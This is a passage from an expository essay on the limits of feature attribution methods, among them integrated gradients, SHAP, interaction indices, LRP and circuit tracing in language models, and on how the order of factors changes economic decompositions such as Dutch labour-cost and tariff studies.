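Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, a test based on the slope at the input distinguishes perfectly between models that respond to an input and models that barely do. A complete and linear method still can't guarantee anything better than guessing, because its attributions also depend on how the model behaves at a distant baseline.

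### From the worst case to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider how often a rule fails across the models axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that if the average of the baseline values raised to the power n is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

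Their calculation leaves out the average of the baseline values, so it is correct only if that average is zero. Even for this simple family, how often the sign misleads depends heavily on the baseline. With n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal proportions, the signs disagree in about 31% of models. With a single baseline of 0.9, which also meets their stated condition, the signs disagree in only about 1%.

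The experiments on trained networks used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, including credit approvals, the ages of abalone and handwritten digits. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and examined 20 test examples. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points.

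This gave them correct answers for two tasks. The first was to say whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it. The second was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input, with the cut-off at the 80th percentile of responses to similar changes. They then tried to predict the answers from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds.

SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. IG generally worked better with every input's minimum as the baseline than with every input's average, but often neither baseline was much better than guessing. Three methods that are more local sometimes did much better on tabular data: the slope itself; SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input.

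On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing, including those without completeness and linearity, so the results are weak evidence against those two properties in particular. The image tests also covered only 10 randomly chosen pixels at a time. The results on tabular data are better evidence, because some local methods succeeded there where SHAP and IG failed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether an output responds to an input, a user can try random values of that input and see if the output changes. If the output never responds to that input, the test cannot give a false positive.

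The number of queries needed depends on how abruptly the model's output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 for each unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05. If the output has changed by 0.01 at some point, it must differ from its original value everywhere within 0.01 of that point. A random query therefore has at least a one-in-five chance of detecting the change, and 11 random queries detect it with a probability above 90%.

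The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For 10 pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 queries. Researchers have proposed more efficient search methods, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it is unclear which tasks these are guaranteed to solve.

The theorem is about what users can infer from methods like IG and SHAP, but later papers often overstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", although IG and SHAP have both properties.

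### What the shares 2 and 3 reveal

A defender of attributions could reply that users often know something about the form of their model. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that attributions describe a linear model exactly. Dividing each attribution by its input's change from the baseline gives the slope for that input, which is the same everywhere.

Another reply is that attributions were not meant to describe small changes near the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret an attribution as an input's contribution to the whole change from the baseline, which is finite and may be large.

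The product x₁x₂ is a good test of both replies. Suppose a user doesn't know the model but sees IG attributions of 2 and 3 for the move from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The user can infer that the output rose by 5, the sum of the attributions. Dividing each attribution by the change in its input gives average slopes of 2 and 1.5 along the straight line, so each input's slope was positive somewhere on the line, though perhaps not at (2, 3).

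If the user also knows that the model is a constant times x₁x₂, the attributions identify the model. For any such model they are 2 and 3 times the constant, so values of 2 and 3 mean that the constant is 1. The total of 5 alone would also give the constant, since it is 5 times the constant. Every model of this form splits the change in the ratio 2 to 3, so the split adds no information to the total.

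A user who knows only that the model is multilinear learns much less, because all the models below have IG and Shapley attributions of 2 and 3 between these points.

| Model | Effect of moving x₁ first | Effect of moving x₁ last | Slope for x₁ at (2, 3) | Slope for x₂ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10x₁ + 7.5x₂ − 4x₁x₂ | 6 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |

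In the last model, raising either input from its current value lowers the output, although both attributions are positive. The user also cannot tell from the attributions whether the inputs interact, since they do not in the first model. Attributions can therefore mislead about small changes even when the model has only two inputs and one product term.

The reply about finite changes is partly right. The effects of moving x₁ first and last average 2 in every row, so the user can infer the average effect of switching x₁. But to find the effect of undoing the change in x₁ while x₂ stays at 3, the user needs the value for moving x₁ last, which is 3 for the product and −2 for the last model.

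One more measurement would settle the matter. If the user moves x₁ alone from the baseline and the output rises by 1, x₁x₂ is the only multilinear model that fits, apart from an added constant. This supports the advice to query the model, and the query takes very little effort when the user already knows the model is multilinear.

If a method satisfies non-decreasing positivity, a negative attribution shows that the output decreases somewhere on a monotone path from the baseline to the input, but not where.

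### Disagreement among equally good models

The results so far concern a single trained model. Caraker and colleagues study what happens when retraining produces a different model that predicts about equally well. They prove that if the inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

"Faithful", "stable", "complete" and "importance" have specific meanings here. A ranking of inputs is faithful if it matches the order of their importance in the model being explained, stable if it does not change when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs without ties. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the output difference. Importance is a single non-negative number for each input across the whole model, such as the input's average absolute SHAP value.

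Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ then make identical predictions on that data, but only x₁ matters in the first and only x₂ in the second. A single ranking for both models must either get the order wrong for one of them or declare a tie. The general proof is just as short and assumes that, for any two correlated inputs in the same group, training can produce good models with opposite rankings of the two.

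Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they consider this a low estimate because their survey could easily miss cases. When inputs are interchangeable in the data, their order can reverse in up to half of retrainings. They give the example of a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are often strongly correlated. Retraining the model with a new random seed could change the main reason given in an applicant's refusal letter.

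The imbalance can be large as well as arbitrary. In their model of gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from many small decision trees, the input that the first tree happens to select gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is more than five.

Their remedy is to train many models and average the importance scores. They report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons reverse, but interchangeable inputs receive tied scores. Averaging the scores for the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ gives both inputs equal importance, which describes the data fairly but not either model.

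This instability is separate from the choice of path. Neither 2x₁ nor 2x₂ contains an interaction, so the attributions for each are the same along every path. Conversely, even if retraining always produced x₁x₂, one would still have to choose how to split the change from (1, 1) to (2, 3) between the inputs. Averaging over retrained models does not determine that split or the baseline.

### Which meanings conflict

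These theorems contrast different meanings of "unique" and "faithful", except for Friedman and Moulin's result, which contrasts two lists of axioms.

| Theorem | Meaning of "unique" | Meaning of "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| van Veelen | One ranking of all countries, with no base country to choose | True to the prices and quantities of the two countries compared (no model is involved) |
| Friedman and Moulin | The only method, or family of methods, that satisfies stated axioms | Completeness, which all the methods satisfy |
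| Bilodeau and colleagues | Fixed by completeness and linearity, and in the counterexamples also the same on every path | Predicting how the model behaves near the input |
| Caraker and colleagues | One ranking for all equally good models, whichever one training produces | Matching the order of importance in each model |

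## Alternatives to dividing the interaction

An attribution method that gives each input a single number has to assign the interaction to one or more of the inputs. The alternatives are to report the interaction separately, hold one factor fixed and explain only the other, or explain the logarithm of the output, which turns a product into a sum.

### The interaction as a separate item

With the interaction listed last, the rise of 5 in the running example becomes 1 + 2 + 2. These numbers come from rewriting the product in terms of distances from the baseline:

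$$x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1-1) + (x_2-1) + (x_1-1)(x_2-1)$$

With more inputs, every group of inputs has a term. Let F(T) be the output when the inputs in group T have their actual values and all the others stay at the baseline. The term for a group S is

$$\phi_S = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,F(T)$$

where |S| is the number of inputs in the group. For a single input, this is the effect of moving it alone, and for a pair it is the interaction from the earlier four-corner formula. For a larger group, it is what remains of the joint change after subtracting the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. The formula uses only outputs with each input at one of its two values, so nobody has to choose a path.

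Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) call these terms synergy functions in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. They prove that no other way of giving a number to every group meets four conditions:

- The numbers sum to the output difference.
- A group gets zero if one of its members has no effect on the output.
- A group gets zero if the output stays constant whenever only its members leave the baseline.
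- Adding a function in which a group has no interaction does not change that group's number.

For a fixed baseline, the expansion is therefore the only method that satisfies the axioms, and it involves no path that could change the result.

The expansion also gives the correct effect of changing an input, which the attributions 2 and 3 do not. Moving x₁ back to 1 while x₂ stays at 3 removes every term that contains x₁, so the output falls by 1 + 2 = 3. In the lending case that Shanklin and colleagues constructed, the largest term in the expansion is the combination of a short credit history and heavy credit use, so a lender that reported the largest terms would list that combination first.

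The result still depends on the baseline. From (0, 0), the same product expands to 0 + 0 + 6, because neither input changes the product while the other is zero. Swapping the baseline and the endpoint also changes the result. Starting from (2, 3), moving x₁ alone back to 1 lowers the product by 3, and moving x₂ alone back to 1 lowers it by 4, so the rise of 5 from (1, 1) to (2, 3) becomes 3 + 4 − 2.

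Switching the reference group changes the sign of the interaction, which can confuse readers. In the earlier wage example, group A earned $11 an hour more from experience than group B. With B as the reference, the gap consists of $6 for the extra years, $3 for the higher rate per year and $2 for the interaction. With A as the reference, the amounts are $8, $5 and −$2. Two analysts can therefore both calculate correctly while one reports that the interaction widens the gap and the other reports that it narrows it.

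Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret the baseline as the absence of the inputs. They warn that methods of this kind may suit a model poorly if no input represents absence.

### The case for reporting it

Blinder mentioned a wage decomposition with an interaction term in a footnote in 1973, but economists rarely use it. Biewen (2013) argues for using it in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*. When two factors produce part of a change only by occurring together, he considers it questionable to ask what percentage is due to each. He applies the same argument to prices and quantities, and suggests that it may matter for price indices.

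His main example is the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. Changes in what the labour market paid for workers' characteristics explain 35% of the rise on their own, tax reforms explain 25%, and everything else explains 49%. The interaction between the labour market and the tax reforms is −12%, and the other interactions are too small to matter.

The term is negative because changes in the labour market left more people too poor to pay income tax, and the reforms, which cut tax rates across the range of taxable incomes, did nothing for them. Shapley attribution gives 29% to the labour market and 20% to taxes, but a policymaker who saw only those two numbers would not learn that the effect of the reforms depended on wages.

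In an older, more extreme case, unemployment in East Germany rose sharply after reunification in 1990, and so did the income gap between people with and without jobs. Adding the later unemployment to the incomes of 1990 barely changes inequality, because the unemployed were not much poorer then. The same unemployment changes inequality a great deal when added to the later incomes, so an average of the two effects describes neither situation.

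Separate reporting also gives consistent results when an analyst merges factors. In the purchasing example from Sun and Sundararajan, the terms are as follows.

| What moves | Contribution to the rise in cost |
|---|---|
| Amount | 1 |
| Price | 44 |
| Exchange rate | 2 |
| Amount and price | 11 |
| Amount and exchange rate | 0.5 |
| Price and exchange rate | 22 |
| All three | 5.5 |
| Sum | 86 |

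Suppose the firm multiplies the price by the exchange rate and treats the result as a single factor, the price in its own currency. The amount's own effect is still 1, the new factor's own effect is 44 + 2 + 22 = 68, and their interaction is 11 + 0.5 + 5.5 = 17. But the amount's Shapley attribution rises from 8.58 with three factors to 9.5 with two, although nothing about the amount has changed.

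One objection is that an interaction term gives no insight. The firm can't use it to decide which department to hold responsible, and here the interactions make up 39 of the 86, or 45% of the rise. Interpreting the term also takes further analysis. Biewen had to examine the income distribution to find out why his interaction term was negative.

Climate scientists who divide a simulated change among its causes have explicitly aimed to avoid a separate interaction term. Jansma (2026) recounts in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* that Lunt and colleagues listed this property, called "purity", as desirable in 2021. They also wanted attributions to change only in sign when the start and end points are swapped. Shapley attributions do this, whereas individual effects of 1 and 2 with an interaction of 2 become −3 and −4 with an interaction of 2.

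Biewen argues that the longer list contains more information, not that Shapley attribution is wrong. Anyone who has the list can calculate the result for every order and the Shapley attributions, but not the other way round. This seems right when the list is short. Someone who needs one number per department can divide the interaction afterwards, and readers can then see that the division is a separate decision.

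### Exponentially many terms

With n inputs, the expansion has 2ⁿ terms, counting the output at the baseline. Twenty inputs have more than a million.

Jansma ran a simplified climate model with 14 factors, including carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic activity. The output was the accumulated warming above 2°C by 2100, measured in degree-years. A full expansion took 16,384 simulations. All the factors together produced 141.3 degree-years, but their separate effects added up to only 108.9. The remaining 23% was spread over 16,369 interaction terms, which are too many to read through.

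Lunt and colleagues had proposed two ways to reduce such a list to one number per factor. One averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors can change. The other calculates every interaction and divides it equally among the factors involved. They found that the two methods agreed for up to four factors and conjectured that they agree for any number.

Jansma proved the conjecture by showing that both methods are the Shapley value. In any order, a group's interaction appears when its last member changes, and that member gets all of it. In a random order, each of the group's k members is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets 1/k of the interaction.

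The proof is useful in practice because researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. With 14 factors, sampling 100 orders takes at most 1,302 simulations. The sample does not recover the individual interactions, so an analyst who wants all of them still has to simulate every combination.

### Stopping at pairs

A compromise is to report single effects and pairs but nothing larger. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) propose a method for this in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. The user chooses a maximum group size k. Groups smaller than k get their terms from the expansion. A group S of size k gets

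$$\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\delta_S F(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

where N is the set of all n inputs and δ_S F(T) is the group's interaction when the inputs in T have already moved.

With two inputs and k = 2, T can only be empty, and the result is again 1, 2 and 2. In the purchasing example, the single effects stay at 1, 44 and 2. The pairs get 12.83, 2.33 and 23.83 instead of 11, 0.5 and 22, because the method divides the three-way interaction of 5.5 equally among them. With k = 1, the method is Shapley attribution. Limiting the length of the list therefore means dividing interactions again, though a larger k leaves less to divide.

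Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry, a dummy axiom and a rule against assigning larger interactions to groups of fewer than k inputs. But other indices also have uniqueness theorems, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) recounts. One of them, the Shapley interaction index, gives single inputs their Shapley attributions and then adds interactions, so it does not satisfy completeness. For the running example, it gives 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 7.

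These indices switch inputs between two values. Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, uses the straight-line path instead. An IG attribution is itself a function of the inputs, so IG can explain it in turn. For two different inputs, this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

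In the example, the mixed derivative is 1 and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ is 1 × 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Γ₂₁ is also 0.5, so the total interaction is 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each IG attribution leaves 1.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂. Adding the interaction to these gives 1.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 5.

The method thus reports only half of the interaction as such and adds the rest to the single effects. From a baseline of (0, 0), it gives each input a single effect of 1.5 and the pair an interaction of 3, although neither input has an effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this a flaw. They propose a version that takes single effects and pairwise interactions from the expansion and uses Integrated Hessians only to distribute interactions among three or more inputs.

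Even so, pair terms can show interactions that single attributions miss. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to give a high output when exactly one of two switches is on. With both switches off as the baseline, IG gives the same attributions when both are on as when both are off. For an exact version of this function, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, those attributions are all zero. The expansion at (1, 1) is 1 + 1 − 2, so each switch adds 1 and the pair term cancels both. Integrated Hessians gives 0.5 for each switch and −1 for the pair.

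Janizek and colleagues also compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad." A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, correctly judged the sentence positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network judged it negative, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

Networks built from ReLU have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Hessians would find no interactions in them. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before calculating interactions. In simulated data with known interactions, their method found the important ones sooner than every other method they tested except, in one comparison, an approximation of the Shapley interaction index. They estimated that computing this index approximation would take 1,000 hours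 for models with 500 inputs.

Photographs have far more inputs, so *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) searches for groups of pixels. The method starts from the pixel with the largest IG attribution in a region of the image, uses second derivatives to find pixels that interact strongly with it, and collects up to a few thousand of them in a set. It then gives each set a score that builds on the interaction expansion.

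Faithfulness was tested by replacing the pixels that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. On everyday photographs, H-Sets scored between 0.26 and 0.38 across four networks, and integrated gradients scored between 0.06 and 0.30. The gap was smaller on photographs of birds, where H-Sets scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and integrated gradients between 0.56 and 0.61.

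These results are only weak evidence that accounting for interactions makes explanations more faithful. When Mehrotra and colleagues started the search from random pixels, H-Sets scored below plain IG on the bird photographs for three of the four networks, so the advantage there depends on IG's starting point. The scores also use absolute values, so a set of pixels that lowers the output cannot get a negative score, and the method could not produce a term like the −2 for the two switches.

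### Giving the product to one factor

In many networks, one factor of a product carries a signal, and the other is a gate that controls how much of the signal passes. An analyst might reasonably explain the signal and take the gate as given.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Each type of layer needs an explicit rule for distributing this quantity, called relevance.

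Suppose a gate of 2 multiplies a signal of 3. The signal-take-all rule gives the whole output of 6 to the signal and nothing to the gate. Another rule gives 3 to each. Neither rule specifies a baseline, but both give the same results as methods that start with both inputs at zero. Changing the gate first and then the signal gives 0 to the gate and 6 to the signal, and Shapley attribution gives 3 to each.

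Researchers tested these rules on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and uses gates to control what it remembers. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) found that the rule Arras and colleagues proposed for such products in 2017 consistently outperformed other recent proposals. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) also found that signal-take-all gave the most relevant results on standard LSTMs.

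The result changed when the researchers adapted the LSTM to make relevance flow through it more directly. Rules that gave the gate a share of the relevance then detected important events earlier in the sequence. In one sequence of states and actions, these rules identified an event called "Moneybag". A rule that takes the gate as given, and so assigns it no relevance, will miss an event that matters because it opens a gate.

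Transformers contain a similar product. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head multiplies the information at a token by an attention weight. An analyst can treat the weights as constants, which assigns all the relevance to the information. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead divides the relevance equally between the weights and the information. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to calculate such scores efficiently by multiplying each input by a gradient computed with modified rules at the attention and normalisation layers.

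When a network multiplies more than two numbers, equal division can give different attributions depending on the order of multiplication. In the purchasing example, the final bill is 5 × 12 × 1.5 = 90. If the network multiplies the amount by the price and then by the exchange rate, the exchange rate gets 45 and the other two get 22.5 each. If it multiplies the price by the exchange rate first, the amount gets 45 instead. The function is the same in both cases, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in their work on IG that Sundararajan and colleagues showed LRP lacks this property. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines another problem, which is that LRP scores for transformers can differ from the effects of removing one input at a time.

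### Frozen attention

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic also hold attention weights fixed, but they say so and treat the weights as a separate problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how they graph the steps a language model takes to reach its next word. The nodes are mainly features, which are patterns of activity that people can often match to a concept, such as "Sally" or "correct answer".

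Two kinds of operation would otherwise make the effects of features on each other nonlinear. The researchers replace the layers that process each token separately with components that imitate them using features. They then record the attention weights and normalisation factors for a particular prompt and treat them as constants. With these frozen, the contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

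$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a_s is how active the source is and w is a fixed weight. The target's total input, before its activation threshold, is exactly the sum of these contributions. A linear function has no interactions, so the split is the same on every path.

Freezing x₁ at 2 has the same effect in the running example. The output becomes 2·x₂, and changing x₂ from 0 to 3 accounts for the full output of 6. But freezing x₂ at 3 would attribute all of it to x₁, so the split is unique only once we choose which factor to freeze.

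Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by switching off features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the original and the frozen model, the results were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. They suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are one reason the effects differ in size.

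The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a text that mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", and it correctly continued with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits how the model found that name, which was by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer B to the letter B in the question, not to anything about 1945. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

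Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed part of the problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before a head turns its attention scores into weights, each score is a product of activity at two tokens. The query token is the one that receives information, and the key token is the one that supplies it. If the activity at each is a sum of features, multiplying out gives

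$$\text{score} = \sum_i\sum_j q_i\,k_j\,m_{ij}$$

plus terms for biases and for activity that the features do not capture. Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the activities of features at the query and key tokens, and mᵢⱼ is a fixed number for each pair. Kamath and colleagues attribute each term to a pair of features and do not divide it between them. This is the interaction expansion from a baseline of zero, like the 0 + 0 + 6 for the product.

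For "Aunt Sally", the expansion showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle name features from the key side of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score and "red" and "banana" lowered it, while other heads did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. Neither colour nor fruit alone determines whether the statement is true, so listing an attribution for each feature separately would poorly describe what these heads do.

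However, the expansion has many pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token, which would mean about 10,000 pairs for each score in each head. The expansion also explains only the scores, not the attention weights computed from them. A token with a high score may still get a low weight if another token scores higher, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competing scores that matter.

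Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They look for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens. Their method needs only one run of the model and no replacement components.

### The logarithm of the output

An analyst can avoid the interaction by explaining the logarithm of the output. A price index stated as a ratio avoids it in the same way when there is only one good. Between (1, 1) and (2, 3), the logarithm rises by ln 6 ≈ 1.79. On every path, x₁ contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and x₂ contributes ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The contribution of x₁ doesn't depend on where x₂ started, so this split also removes part of the dependence on the baseline.

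But the logarithmic attribution explains a sixfold increase instead of a rise of 5, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. Doubling x₁ always adds 0.69 to the logarithm of the bill, but it adds 1 to the bill itself if x₂ is 1 and 3 if x₂ is 3. Dividing the 5 in proportion to the logarithms gives 1.93 and 3.07, the same result as the logarithmic path, so an analyst who gets an answer in dollars this way has still chosen a path.

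The method also requires a positive output that is purely a product, so it fails if the bill includes a fixed delivery charge of 1. The bill then rises from 2 to 7, and its logarithm rises by 1.25. Of that rise, x₁ contributes 0.41 if it moves first and 0.56 if it moves second. Biewen found an interaction in the logarithm of wages for a similar reason. The average logarithm differed by 0.145 between services and other sectors. Workers' characteristics contributed 0.083, the pay for those characteristics another 0.083, and the interaction −0.021. Taking the logarithm did not remove the interaction because the logarithm of wages itself depends on characteristics multiplied by their pay rates.

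Taking the logarithm of an output can even create an interaction, as it does for the sum x₁ + x₂. When the inputs change from (1, 1) to (2, 3), x₁ contributes 0.41 to ln(x₁ + x₂) if it changes first and 0.22 if it changes second. Whether two inputs interact therefore depends on the scale used for the output as well as on the model.

This choice is unavoidable for a classifier, because the same model has both a score and a probability. In the earlier logistic example, two inputs add 1 and 3 to a score that starts at 0. The score is the logarithm of the odds, and the inputs do not interact on that scale. On the probability scale, the first input alone adds 0.23 and the second alone adds 0.45, but together they add 0.48, so the interaction is −0.20.

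A lender that approves everyone above a certain probability can explain the score instead of the probability without changing any decision, because a higher score always means a higher probability. A purchasing manager who has to account for a bill in dollars can't explain a different quantity instead.

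## How far decompositions differ on economic data

An analyst who divides all of a change in an amount of money among its causes has to choose how to split it. Some economists have measured how much this choice matters by calculating many equally valid decompositions of the same change.

### Twenty-four splits of Dutch labour costs

The most cited comparison is by Dietzenbacher and Los (2005), in *Técnicas de descomposición estructural*, a Spanish translation of *Structural decomposition techniques* (1998). They decomposed the change in labour costs between 1986 and 1992 in each of 214 Dutch industries. Their data were input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others and what it sells to final users such as households and exporters. The calculation multiplies four factors:

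$$w = \hat{u}\,L\,B\,f$$

Here w lists each industry's labour costs, and û holds the labour cost per unit of output. L represents technology, meaning how much each industry must produce, directly and through its customers, to deliver one unit of each final product. B is the mix of final demand, or how each kind of final user divides spending among products, and f is the level of that spending.

Four factors can change one at a time in 24 different orders, and each order gives a way to split the total change among them. Dietzenbacher and Los see no theoretical reason to prefer one split to another. In bars and restaurants, labour costs rose from 189 to 416 million guilders. The table gives each factor's share of that rise.

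| Cause | Smallest share | Largest share | In one order | In another order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit | 7% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| Technology | 8% | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Mix of final demand | 37% | 53% | 53% | 37% |
| Level of final demand | 26% | 44% | 26% | 44% |

The mix of demand matters twice as much as its level in one order, but less than its level in the other. An economist who calculated only one of these splits could confidently draw a conclusion about restaurants that the other would contradict.

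Labour cost per unit is an example of how the gaps arise. Its contribution is the rise in cost per unit times output. The value of restaurant output roughly doubled over the six years, so the contribution is 16.1 million guilders at the old output and 32.6 million at the new. Order matters more in industries that grow quickly. The gap between a cause's largest and smallest contributions averaged 50% of its mean contribution in the five industries where labour costs grew fastest, compared with 31% in the five with the largest increases in guilders.

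Across all the industries, the average gap ranged from 31% for the level of demand to 60% for its mix. A similar decomposition of imports gave gaps of 38% to 67%. A gap of 50% means that the contribution ranges from about 75% to about 125% of its mean.

Decompositions still differ when their results are summed over industries. Total labour costs rose by 79.2 billion guilders, of which the level of demand contributed between 47.9 and 54.5 billion, depending on the decomposition. That gap is only 13% of the mean, but the gap for the mix of demand is 44%. Merging the 214 industries into 27 before the calculation reduced the average gap for technology only from 55% to 50%.

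The tables use current prices, so the study's "technology" component also includes price changes. This limits what the results show about Dutch industry, but it doesn't weaken the comparison of orders, because all 24 use the same tables.

### Shortcuts to a single answer

Few researchers calculate all 24 splits. Many average only the results from one order and its reverse, called the polar forms. Dietzenbacher and Los found that, across industries, this polar average was typically within about 1% of the average of all 24, although individual industries could differ by more.

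The choice of which two orders to average can matter when the changes are large. In the earlier purchasing example, where the price rises twelvefold, the contribution attributed to the amount is 9.5 if the analyst averages the results from the order amount, price, exchange rate and its reverse. It is 6.75 if the analyst uses the order price, amount, exchange rate and its reverse instead. The average over all six orders is 8.58.

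Comparing only the polar forms also understates the disagreement. For technology's effect on labour costs, the gap between the two forms was less than half the full range across all decompositions in 54% of industries. A researcher who calculated only these two might conclude that the order hardly matters.

Another common shortcut multiplies each factor's change by the averages of the other factors' initial and final values. As in the purchasing example, the results don't add up exactly, but in the Dutch data the error averaged only 0.75% of the change in an industry's labour costs. When Dietzenbacher and Los instead took all the weights from a single year, the interactions caused larger errors, averaging 25% with 1986 weights and 23% with 1992 weights.

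Mid-point weights are attractive because they need only one calculation and treat all factors alike. But Dietzenbacher and Los conclude in their 1998 abstract that this apparent solution "only conceals the problem", and they regard the mid-point result as, at best, one more candidate. The mid-point split nearly adds up to the total change, but this is weak evidence for it because 24 conflicting splits add up exactly.

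### The logarithmic path on the same data

de Boer (2006), in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, applied Montgomery's formula, which follows the logarithmic path, to the same Dutch tables. The results were close to the average of the 24 orders in seven of the ten industries that Dietzenbacher and Los had listed. In the other three, some fell far outside the range of all 24.

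Shops and hauliers add a margin to the price of the goods they handle, and part of the difficulty was that the available tables did not show how to assign these margins to buyers. The 1998 article does not explain how it treated them, so de Boer tried two treatments. One spread the margins over all buyers, and the other made them a separate category of final demand. The table is in millions of guilders.

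| Industry and cause | Range over 24 orders | Average of 24 | Montgomery, margins spread | Montgomery, margins separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, mix of demand | 83.1 to 120.3 | 101.3 | 104.1 | 104.1 |
| Restaurants, level of demand | 59.3 to 99.3 | 78.8 | 74.9 | 76.6 |
| Retail, technology | 6.6 to 9.2 | 7.8 | 342.1 | −8.7 |
| Railways and communications, labour cost per unit | 363.0 to 519.9 | 439.8 | 317.9 | 317.9 |

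In retail, changing the treatment of margins shifts the contribution of technology by about 351 million guilders, while changing the order shifts it by less than 3 million. Varying only the order can therefore miss a larger source of disagreement. Jensen, in *Sense and sensitivity of structural decomposition analysis*, reports from experience at Statistics Denmark that choices made before the analysis can affect its results and probably its conclusions, such as whether to measure quantities in the prices of a fixed year or of the previous year.

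Margins do not obviously explain the railway result, because both treatments give the same number. The logarithmic path may be responsible. Suppose sales to one customer fall from 100 to 0.01 while sales to another rise from 0.01 to 100. Total sales are the same in both years, but halfway along the logarithmic path each customer buys 1, for a total of 2. A cause whose effect is proportional to sales then gets less credit than it would if calculated from either year's sales.

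Montgomery's formula appeals to de Boer because it needs one calculation instead of 24 and has a basis in index-number theory. The close match in seven industries supports using it in place of the average, but doesn't show that either is correct, since two methods that divide interactions in similar ways will give similar answers.

### Three packages of tariff cuts

The order can also change the sign of a contribution. Harrison and colleagues (1999) reran a simulation of free trade around the Pacific in GTAP, a model of the world economy. The simulation had three packages of cuts in import barriers. One removed barriers between members of the trade group APEC, another removed APEC's barriers against other countries, and the third removed those countries' barriers against APEC.

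Together, the packages lowered North America's welfare by $2,252 million. The table shows how each method divides this total, in millions of dollars. "Within", "into" and "out of" refer to trade within APEC, into it and out of it.

| Order of the cuts | Within APEC | Into APEC | Out of APEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within, into, out of | −6,611 | −10,108 | 14,467 |
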